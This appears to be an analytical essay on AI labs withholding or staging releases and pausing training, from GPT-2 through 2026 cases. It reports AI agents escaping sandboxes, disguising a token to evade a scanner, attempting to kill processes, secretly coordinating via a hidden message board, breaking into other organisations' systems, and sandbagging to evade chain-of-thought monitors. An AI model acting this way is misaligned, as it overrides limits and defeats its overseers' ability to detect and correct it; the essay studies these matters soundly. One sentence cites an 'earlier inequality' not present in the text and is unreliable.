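The best-known cases are also a biased sample, because journalists and lawyers look for reviews that a company skipped or rushed. A review that delayed a product for a month rarely makes the news. Without a record of those delays, nobody outside OpenAI can say how often the company acted on its staff's doubts.

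## Systems withheld or released in stages, from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

OpenAI announced in 2019 that it was holding back GPT-2 and explained why, and Anthropic did the same with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Companies choose which delays to publicize, so these cases are no more representative than the rushed launches. But outsiders can at least compare what each company feared with the evidence it had, and see what persuaded it to go ahead.

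### GPT-2, February to November 2019

GPT-2 was a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would release only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages.

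OpenAI had no evidence that anyone had done this. It was judging by the model's writing, which was unusually good for the time but unreliable. About half the samples were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit, but the model could do badly on technical ones. It also sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. The digital rights group EFF took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but criticized the company for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

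OpenAI then released the model in stages. The February version had 124 million parameters (weights), about 8% of the full model's total. OpenAI released versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Before each of these releases, it could watch how people used the smaller model. Meanwhile, researchers at Cornell, the Middlebury Institute, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas studied the larger versions under agreements with OpenAI.

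The Cornell researchers tested whether people believed GPT-2's articles, using samples that a person had helped to select, as a propagandist might. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group found the articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. This result made OpenAI more cautious.

In a later survey, readers gave the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The 774-million version was already public and had scored nearly as high as the full model, so OpenAI concluded that releasing the full model would add little danger. Researchers at Middlebury had shown that misuse was possible by training versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists.

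OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but most of the articles such a detector flags could still be human-written. If 1% of the articles on a website were machine-written and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of the human-written ones, only about 16% of the flagged articles would be machine-written. If the detector were right 99.9% of the time on both kinds, the figure would be about 91%. OpenAI thought a working system would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy.

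OpenAI's staff looked for misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring websites and anonymous forums where people had organized disinformation and hate campaigns. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that they found some discussion of misusing the model but no sign that anyone was writing the code to do it. The people discussing it seemed to know little about the technology, and most had lost interest by mid-May. The staff thought press coverage of GPT-2 had prompted the discussion, so OpenAI's warning may have created some of the interest in misuse. They also acknowledged that they couldn't see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

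OpenAI released the full model in November, citing the lack of strong evidence of misuse as one reason. By then the restriction was also losing its effect, because more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and other developers had published larger models since August. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to publish a copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University published theirs, partly to show how easily GPT-2 could be replicated. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway because it wanted to give other developers a complete example of a staged release.

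Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* calls the fear of misinformation from GPT-2 overblown in hindsight. That seems right, but OpenAI could not have been sure of it in February 2019. Holding back the full model while checking also did little harm, since researchers could use the smaller versions and the company wasn't selling the model. Evidence from each stage influenced the next decision, both for and against further release, unlike in an approval process that always ends in a launch.

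### Image generators in 2022

OpenAI limited the number of people who could use DALL·E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. It started in the spring of 2022 with 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, and soon added up to 1,000 users a week. On July 20 it began inviting a million people from its waiting list, as it announced in *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022). It dropped the waiting list in September. By then, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), more than 1.5 million people were making over 2 million images a day.

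OpenAI was worried about fake pictures of real people and about sexual or violent images. The waiting list gave it time to improve its filters while the number of users was still manageable. But in August, a month before the list ended, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a comparable image generator, so anyone with a good graphics card could make images without OpenAI's filters.

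Google was more cautious with Imagen, which it announced in May 2022 without releasing the code or a public demonstration. Google said that people might misuse the model and that its training data contained pornography, racist language and harmful stereotypes. That November, it let people try a version that could draw only a few kinds of things. It did not add an Imagen model to its Bard chatbot until February 2024, more than a year after DALL·E 2 became available to everyone.

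### Voice cloning

Three companies also held back programs that imitate a person's voice. In June 2023, Meta announced Voicebox, which needed only a two-second sample, but kept the model and code private. In March 2024, OpenAI described Voice Engine, which copies a voice from a 15-second sample, but offered it only to a few partners, who had to get the speaker's consent. Microsoft followed in June 2024 with VALL-E 2, which it called purely a research project. All three companies feared that people would use the technology to impersonate others. OpenAI also urged banks to stop using voices to identify their customers.

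However, a startup called ElevenLabs had opened a voice-cloning service to the public in January 2023, before any of these announcements. Within days, trolls were using it to make celebrities appear to say racist and violent things. A year later, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary election. The large companies' restraint did not prevent the harm they feared, because people used other tools.

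OpenAI kept its restrictions despite those rival products. Voice Engine remained in a limited trial in March 2025, a year after its announcement. That spring, Resemble AI published Chatterbox, a free, downloadable program that could clone a voice from a few seconds of speech. In the earlier inequality, s was close to 1 for most of this time, so OpenAI's caution prevented little. The restrictions may have been easy to keep because OpenAI earned its money from ChatGPT and voice cloning was a sideline.

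### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

Anthropic had much stronger evidence about Mythos Preview than OpenAI had about GPT-2. On April 7, *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic feared that attackers with such a model could break into hospitals, banks and power grids much more often and more cheaply.

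The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a computer just by connecting to it. It had found another in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, it had combined several flaws to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine. The search that uncovered the OpenBSD flaw took 1,000 runs and cost about $20,000 in computing, according to Understanding AI.

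To attack software through a flaw, someone has to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. Anthropic tested how often its models could do this for the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced a working exploit less than 1% of the time, compared with 72% for Mythos Preview. The test left out Firefox's other defenses, and most of the successes relied on two flaws that Mozilla, Firefox's maker, had already fixed. Without those two flaws, Mythos Preview usually made only partial progress toward a working exploit.

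In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic acknowledges that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, but thinks Mythos Preview is better at finding the most sophisticated ones and at exploiting them. Outside tests support this. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. The case for restricting the model therefore rests mainly on its ability to exploit flaws.

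Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. They could use it only for security work, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage. In June it expanded the program to about 200 organizations in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Anthropic wanted these organizations to fix as many security flaws as possible before other companies had models as good. Understanding AI suggested that Anthropic might also have limited access because it was short of computing power or wanted to protect its lead.

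### The race to fix the flaws

The partners soon found more flaws than people could fix. *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (May 22, 2026) reported that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. While testing the model, Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

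Open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain, was a harder problem. Anthropic had used the model to scan more than 1,000 such projects, and the model had flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 62.4% as both real and serious. If the same share holds for the rest, nearly 3,900 of the flagged flaws were real and serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 to the maintainers, who had fixed 75.

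That is about 14% of the reported flaws and only 2% of the estimated total. Anthropic pointed out that maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and that it was probably missing some unannounced fixes. But it also admitted that the maintainers were overloaded, and that some had asked it to report flaws more slowly.

The security firm VulnCheck gave a less favorable count about five months after the program began. Of 26,153 findings, Anthropic had listed 2,736 in its public ledger, and only 202 had been marked as fixed, or 0.8% of all findings. That percentage is misleadingly low because nobody could fix a flaw that Anthropic had not yet reported. Maintainers had fixed about 9% of the roughly 2,300 flaws that Anthropic had reported and not withdrawn, which is still low.

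### Fable 5 and the end of the restriction

In its May 22 update, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos Preview. On June 9, nine weeks after the April announcement, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and called its new safeguards robust enough.

Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, only to the existing partners. Fable 5 has the same weights but different safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers detect requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, or about copying the model's abilities into a rival model. When they flag a request to Fable 5, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic made the classifiers deliberately broad, so they also flag harmless questions, including most of those about biology and chemistry. It reported that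 they flagged requests in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Before the release, Anthropic invited outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that works for almost any request. They found none in more than 1,000 hours of trying. Another tester used 30 publicly known tricks, and Fable 5 carried out none of the harmful requests. But Britain's AI Security Institute made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a short initial test. Anthropic expects it can't rule out such methods completely, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch attackers before they do much damage.

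Anthropic had been improving these safeguards for months. It could have developed most of them well before May 22 and still have been unsure of them until the last tests, which makes its change of assessment in 18 days less surprising. But the release did not depend on the state of the software that Glasswing was meant to protect. Anthropic had promised to wait for safeguards, and maintainers had fixed only a small share of the software's flaws by the time of the release.

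Three days after the release, the US government imposed the export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw both models, because it feared that people could get around Fable's protections. On June 26 officials allowed Mythos 5 to return for a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies, according to Fortune (2026). The public had to wait until July 1 for Fable 5, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Restoring the model without cyber safeguards to a few users several days before anyone could use the safer version makes sense if the danger comes mainly from who is using the model.

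Anthropic has kept this division. On September 1 it released Fable 5.1 to everyone and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). It also relaxed the safeguards slightly and now lets Fable users do some searching for vulnerabilities. In October it introduced three levels of access for security professionals. The public waited nine weeks for a model about as capable as Mythos Preview in most subjects, but six months later people still needed Anthropic's approval to use its full hacking skills.

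### Astra's cyber features and the GLM-5.3 weights

OpenAI took a similar approach with Astra, the model for which it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. On September 1, 2026, it told reporters that the model would come out soon but only a small group of "alpha testers" would get its most advanced cyber features. The group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*. OpenAI planned to admit more defenders once it was confident that the model would help them without helping attackers too much. It had already delayed the launch by some weeks after the Hugging Face break-in.

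Like Mythos, OpenAI's Astra had carried out attacks in tests. On a benchmark of 20 serious flaws, it did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. It also refused 91.5% of inappropriate cyber requests in one test, compared with 59% for Sol.

A refusal rate of 91.5% is still weak protection if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model may refuse every version of one request and accept every version of another, and OpenAI also monitors users. But the calculation shows why OpenAI didn't rely on refusals alone and also limited who could use the features.

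Restrictions like these can hurt defenders too. When OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to fight the attack, but they refused, so it had to use a Chinese open-weight model instead. Special access for defenders solves this only for those who have it before an attack begins.

Developers can't restrict a model in this way once they publish its weights, so they have to delay before publishing. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of its model GLM-5.3. Even a short delay matters more here than a similar one for Fable, because it is the last chance to change the decision.

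### What the cases have in common

| System | Main feared harm | Restriction | How long it lasted | What had changed by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Fake news, spam, impersonation | Smaller versions first | 9 months | OpenAI saw little misuse; others had published larger models |
| DALL·E 2 (2022) | Fake, sexual or violent images | Waiting list | About 6 months | OpenAI had better filters; Stable Diffusion was public |
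| Imagen (2022) | Misuse, harmful stereotypes | No public model at first | About 20 months until its use in Bard | Rival image generators were widely available |
| Voice Engine (2024) | Impersonation | A few partners | At least a year | Still restricted in March 2025, despite rival products |
| Mythos Preview (2026) | Cyberattacks | Selected defenders | 9 weeks until Fable 5; full cyber skills still restricted in October | Anthropic had new classifiers |
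| Astra's cyber features (2026) | Cyberattacks | Selected defenders | Began in September | OpenAI planned to expand access gradually |

Misuse was the main fear in every case. Misalignment played a smaller part in the decision about Mythos Preview, whose early versions had sometimes taken reckless actions inside Anthropic. The company warned its partners not to use the model where such actions could cause harm that was hard to reverse. Fable 5 also has a classifier that blocks some work on building frontier AI models. Anthropic added it because it feared helping other developers build dangerous systems faster, possibly without good safeguards.

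Companies may have restricted models over misuse more often than over misalignment because they had better evidence of misuse. Testers can show that a model writes a working exploit, but developers rarely have equally clear evidence that a model has dangerous aims of its own. Restricting access also protects more against misuse than against misalignment.

In all six cases the company had already trained the model. The table covers only withheld models, so it can't establish whether labs are more willing to delay a release than a training run. A company that decides not to train a model has nothing to show the public and little reason to announce the decision.

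The claim that restrictions last weeks or months is true of GPT-2, DALL·E 2 and the wait for Fable 5, but not of Imagen or Voice Engine. How long a restriction lasted doesn't seem to depend much on how severe the feared harm was. Google withheld an image generator from the public for longer than Anthropic withheld a model that could break into operating systems. Commercial importance may explain more of the difference. Anthropic's main business is selling its best language models, while Google had no comparable business selling images in 2022. Six cases are too few to separate this from other explanations, such as how quickly each company could build good filters.

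The restrictions have also become more precise. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the larger versions of GPT-2 from nearly everyone, regardless of how they planned to use them. By 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI could release most of a model's abilities and restrict a few subjects to people they trusted. A company that can sell a model while holding back the dangerous part sacrifices much less revenue, so it is more likely to show restraint. But the public now has access to the same weights through a filter, so a jailbreak could expose abilities that would have stayed out of reach if the company had withheld the model completely.

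### Whether any restriction prevented harm

Nobody has shown that any of these restrictions prevented a particular harm. Later events suggest that GPT-2 posed little danger, since OpenAI reported no large-scale misuse of the versions it had released and fears about the full model proved exaggerated. Voice cloning can do a lot of harm, but people who wanted to impersonate someone could use ElevenLabs instead. The waiting list for DALL·E 2 probably kept some people from making harmful images for a few months, although nobody can count how many they would have made.

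Mythos Preview is the strongest candidate for a case where withholding a model prevented harm. Attackers could not use it for nine weeks, while defenders used it to fix flaws, including hundreds in Firefox. Anthropic also reports that the model helped a bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, but the bank might have benefited in the same way if Anthropic had released the model to everyone. Only the harm that attackers would have done with the model during those weeks counts in favor of withholding it.

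Some of that harm would probably have been serious. In one test, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a publicly disclosed flaw in Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Many people take far longer to install an update, so attackers with the model could have targeted their computers even after Microsoft had published a fix. The restriction therefore likely prevented some attacks, though this evidence doesn't show that it prevented any specific one.

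Better evidence might still emerge. If attackers with a newer model try to exploit a flaw that Glasswing's partners fixed in April or May 2026, and the fix stops them, investigators can trace the failed attack to the partners' head start. By the time of VulnCheck's count, however, maintainers had fixed few of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. For the unfixed flaws, the restriction only delayed when more people could find them.

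## The pauses in training and internal use in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their training for safety reasons. When companies held back GPT-2 or Mythos Preview, they had already trained the model and mainly feared what other people would do with it. This time, the companies also feared what models might do on their own during training and tests. Neither company had proof that continuing would cause a catastrophe, so these pauses are the nearest thing to a test of whether a lab will stop without such proof.

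### The suspension of a long-running model

OpenAI's first pause affected internal use, not training. The company let some of its staff use a model built to work by itself for very long periods. It monitored that use, and suspended access when the model misbehaved in ways the company's tests had not covered. Around May, before giving staff access, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old problem about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. It described the episode on July 20 in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

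In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but it followed the contest's instructions to post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It was running in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have kept it off the internet. Earlier models gave up at this point, but this one spent an hour looking for a flaw, found one and posted its results. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries credited it, including one produced by an Anthropic model.

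In another case, the model noticed that other systems had submitted private solutions to the problem it was working on, and it tried to get them. A scanner blocked it after spotting an authentication token, which works like a password. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them and put them back together when the program ran. It openly explained that it did this to get around the scanner.

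Each step of such a plan can look harmless, so OpenAI added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. The company also built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. When it replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One of the misses was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill. The command did nothing only because it timed out, so the rating fits the result but understates the seriousness of what the model attempted.

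OpenAI had restored limited access several weeks before it published this account. It had acted as a careful organization should by stopping the use of a valuable model before it did any serious damage. But this pause was also easy to make, because it only took a new tool away from a limited group for a while.

### The Hugging Face break-in

On July 20, OpenAI shut down the service that its models used to run code during training, because it had discovered that AI agents had compromised its research systems. The next day it disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that the agents had also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

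OpenAI staff later told a security conference that the agents had been working together for months before the break-in, leaving each other notes on a message board that no employee knew about. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that watching agents' logs closely was "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI had monitored the work it considered riskiest, but not every run in which a model used tools.

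OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its best models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and announced this pause on August 18, after it had ended.

### The finding on Astra

On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which had played no part in the break-in. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

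OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines Critical cyber capability in two ways. A model meets the first definition if it can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-defended critical systems without human help. (A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.) It meets the second if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal. If a model meets either definition, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

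OpenAI paused only the activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, and it monitored all of Astra's work with tools. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

Mowshowitz argues that labs now treat such thresholds seriously but not literally. He expects a lab to act on an obviously risky model even if it falls just short of a threshold, and to find a way around the rule if a model crosses the threshold but seems harmless. OpenAI's response fits the first half of this prediction. It made sacrifices before it was sure that its rule applied, though the steps it took were milder than the rule, read literally, required.

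### What stopped and what carried on

| What OpenAI stopped | For how long | What carried on or came back |
|---|---|---|
| Staff access to the long-running model | Ended several weeks before July 20 | Limited access, with a new monitor |
| Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | From about July 20, with staff restarting them case by case | A more restricted way to run code |
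| RL training on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Work to test the new safeguards |
| The largest planned RL run | Until August 28 | Smaller training runs and tests |
| Astra work below the new security standard | From August 7; much of it still paused on August 18 | Astra training and tests that met the standard |

Other research and work on OpenAI's products also continued. *Research acceleration* (2026) provides unusually good evidence of how partial the slowdown was, including figures on how the company divided its computing power among RL projects. In the week after August 7, the allocation to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall.

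These numbers imply that total computing use fell by a little over 2%. Suppose Astra-class work had used 100 units of computing. It lost 59.2 units, and other models gained 85% of that, or about 50. This was a 17.2% increase for them, so they must have had about 293 units before. The total therefore fell from 393 units to 384.

Moving the chips to other models was a sensible response if the danger came from Astra's hacking skills, but a 2% cut made almost no difference if AI in general was advancing too fast for safety work to keep up. OpenAI wrote that any discussion of pacing should cover what happens to the computing power that new controls free up. These figures describe only the week after the Astra finding. RL training had already fallen sharply after July 20, and most of the Astra-class computing between then and August 6 went into testing safety and security improvements.

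OpenAI wrote that the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the break-in had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The new monitoring may cost much more over time. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the model use being monitored. A lab with a fixed amount of computing for such work could therefore do about 17% less of it (1 − 1/1.2), about the same loss as stopping that work for nearly nine weeks every year. Permanent monitoring could easily be a larger loss than the two-week pause, which attracted more attention.

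### The restart and the release of Astra

On August 18, OpenAI said it was holding back its largest planned RL run while it tested its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment. It restarted the run ten days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, said that new safety and security requirements were in place, although the company was still holding back some smaller experiments.

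OpenAI also confirmed that Astra had Critical capability. In tests run by experts, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them so that opening a single file let it run commands on the computer. It had also gone from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-defended operating system. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical capability.

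The best evidence of Astra's alignment came from a test based on the Hugging Face incident. Researchers gave models some of the hardest hacking tasks and left them tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. In another test, Astra never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had refused permission for an action.

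This is a big improvement, but a model that never misbehaves in a test may still do so occasionally in use. A model that misbehaves 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all of 100 independent tests, yet it would misbehave about 300 times in 10,000 tasks. A model may also recognize a test and behave better because of it.

The results are stronger evidence for releasing Astra than for restarting the large run, which was meant to produce future versions of it, because OpenAI could not test models that did not exist yet. To justify the restart, it had to rely mostly on stronger containment, monitoring, and the hope that the next version would be as well behaved as the current one. Yudkowsky and Byrnes worry about this gap between weaker and stronger models, and a few weeks of security work could not close it.

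The monitoring had also become less reliable in one respect. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra controls this text better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and could sometimes carry out sabotage. OpenAI had little evidence that Astra would do this without being told to.

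That makes another encouraging result harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. Suppose both models misbehaved in 2% of tasks, and the monitors caught 80% of Sol's misbehavior but only 40% of Astra's. Astra would get half as many flags without behaving any better. The test with tempting targets is more convincing because it measures what the model does, regardless of what it writes in its reasoning.

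OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model became Critical, but it was still using the 2025 definition when it confirmed the finding on September 1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, is the closest public equivalent to the promised rewrite and describes safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Under the new arrangements, models train without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

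### Anthropic's Risk Report and "Model 2"

While OpenAI was deciding what to do with Astra, Anthropic published its August Risk Report, a 186-page assessment of the dangers from its own models. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported Anthropic's position that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in the report.

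Anthropic also revealed that its staff were heavily using a model it called Model 2, which seemed more powerful than Mythos 5. Anthropic had no plans to release it. The company explained in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that it regularly trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release.

Mowshowitz's review of the report, *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives figures that show why Model 2 is hard to classify. On Anthropic's general capability index, it was only about a month of normal progress ahead. Anthropic also tested whether models could find the cause of problems its own researchers had once had to solve. Model 2 succeeded 62.8% of the time, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%.

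Keeping Model 2 off the market does little about misalignment, since the model was already writing code and generating data inside Anthropic. The company reviewed the model before deploying it internally and first tried it where controls were better. But Mowshowitz points out that the review was short, consisted mostly of discussions among key people, and relied on evidence from earlier versions of the model.

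The conclusion that misalignment risk was low rested on a calculation in principle, though Anthropic could not fill in most of the numbers. It divided misalignment into the kind it knew about, unknown misalignment that would show up almost everywhere, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in certain situations. For each kind,

risk = probability × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

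Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is misaligned and would cause $1 trillion of harm. If safeguards prevent 90% of that harm, the expected harm is $1 billion. If they prevent only half, it is $5 billion. The expected harm therefore depends heavily on whether Anthropic would notice and stop a misbehaving model.

Anthropic's monitors covered much of its staff's use of common coding tools but only samples of some other activity. Researchers read roughly 50 suspicious sessions a week. Anthropic admitted that a model could in principle predict some of the gaps and that there were simple ways to disable the monitoring. It also said that its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models' abilities, which made it less confident than before about Model 2.

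Mowshowitz thought the arguments were weaker than he had expected, and was inclined to call the risk "medium". He also noticed that Anthropic had retroactively changed its February rating to "low". The new rating therefore reflects Anthropic's loss of confidence in its earlier judgment as much as any increase in danger since then.

### The pause that Anthropic disclosed later

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused, although in mid-August only OpenAI appeared to have done so. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune on September 2 that Anthropic had just revealed that it stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after incidents that came to light in late July and early August.

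Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems three times during security tests. Anthropic had turned off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, and an outside company's test environment had given the models internet access by mistake. Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet in a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute, which had given it access on purpose.

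The office of US Representative Casar pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident happened in April and that nobody noticed it for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. By Mowshowitz's count, models ran with unintended internet access 141,006 times and broke into real systems in three of those runs, or about one in 47,000. If a model misbehaved at that rate, 1,000 tests would have about a 2% chance of revealing it.

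Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It called alignment "unsettled science" and gave this as one reason for supporting coordinated, verifiable pacing. It also moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

Anthropic's pause was probably under way, or had just ended, when it published the Risk Report on August 14. The company could have believed, without contradiction, that its models were safe enough to use and that it had to repair its training environment before making more. But people who read in August that Anthropic saw no need for a pause would not have guessed that it had stopped training some models.

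The labs therefore differed more in their announcements than in their actions. OpenAI linked its slowdown to a dangerous capability and a possible shortage of evidence about alignment. Anthropic defended its existing safeguards, and explained its pause only when it was ready to resume.

### What made the labs stop

Judging by the dates, accidents seem to have prompted both pauses. OpenAI restricted training on July 20, more than two weeks before it reached its conclusion about Astra. It told reporters that the new safeguards were not only a reaction to the Hugging Face incident, and they did go beyond fixing one flaw. But OpenAI itself wrote that it had paused the RL training after the incident. Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's accident and then found its own.

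The companies' written rules help to explain what happened next. OpenAI's framework has a Critical level for cyberattacks, so the company had to decide whether the new results on Astra met it. Anthropic's Risk Report concentrated on misaligned AI, automated research, and biological and chemical weapons, and did not treat cyberattacks as a separate main threat. Anthropic's rules had not even required it to restrict the release of Mythos Preview.

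OpenAI's framework also gives a lab that wants to avoid a pause a reason to deny that a model has crossed a threshold, a weakness that GovAI saw in Anthropic's old policy. OpenAI still announced the finding within a day, on preliminary evidence. This counts in favor of its safety culture, although Astra did so well in the tests that a confident denial would have been hard to defend.

Staff pressure probably mattered, but it is harder to tell when it had an effect. OpenAI had already stopped RL training when 330 of its employees' names appeared on *Pacing the Frontier* on July 28, so the statement did not cause that decision. The same worries may have influenced managers earlier. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that, without a pause, more researchers would have left OpenAI. Several senior people had recently left, including Joshua Achiam, Sandhini Agarwal and Johannes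 Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Their departures could have given managers reason to worry about losing staff, or removed some of the people most likely to argue for caution.

The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and was partly responsible for that caution. OpenAI denied this and said the team still existed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). If the newspaper was right, OpenAI weakened part of its safety organization in the same month that it paused training.

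Safety culture doesn't explain the timing of the pauses well, since for months neither lab noticed what its agents were doing. Workers at a nuclear plant are supposed to investigate odd instrument readings, and secret notes between AI agents are a similar warning sign. Culture might better explain how far the labs went afterward. The accident made some response almost unavoidable, but OpenAI could have repaired its sandboxes and restarted everything. Instead, it kept its largest run paused for longer and demanded evidence about the model's behavior as well as the security of its surroundings.

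### Whether this was real restraint

A skeptic could reasonably say that OpenAI paused too late and did too little. It let agents collaborate in secret for months, paused only after they had broken into other organizations' systems, and then moved most of the computing power Astra lost to other models. Its main RL pause lasted two weeks. Even if it held back the largest run starting on July 20, that delay lasted less than six weeks. If labs pause only after an accident, their pauses won't reassure anyone who fears that the first serious accident will be irreversible.

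The Astra decision is a partial answer to this. OpenAI restricted Astra because of what it might be able to do, even though the model had not escaped or attacked anyone. However, the company did so 17 days after disclosing the break-in, while under intense scrutiny, and nobody can tell whether it would have been as cautious otherwise. Altman and Brockman later referred to a pause in training and testing in September, so the restraint may have outlasted the immediate alarm.

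Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director who had criticized the company's secrecy over ChatGPT, called the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for the future. Axios reports that she argued pacing means labs give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they are made to, rather than waiting for a fixed period.

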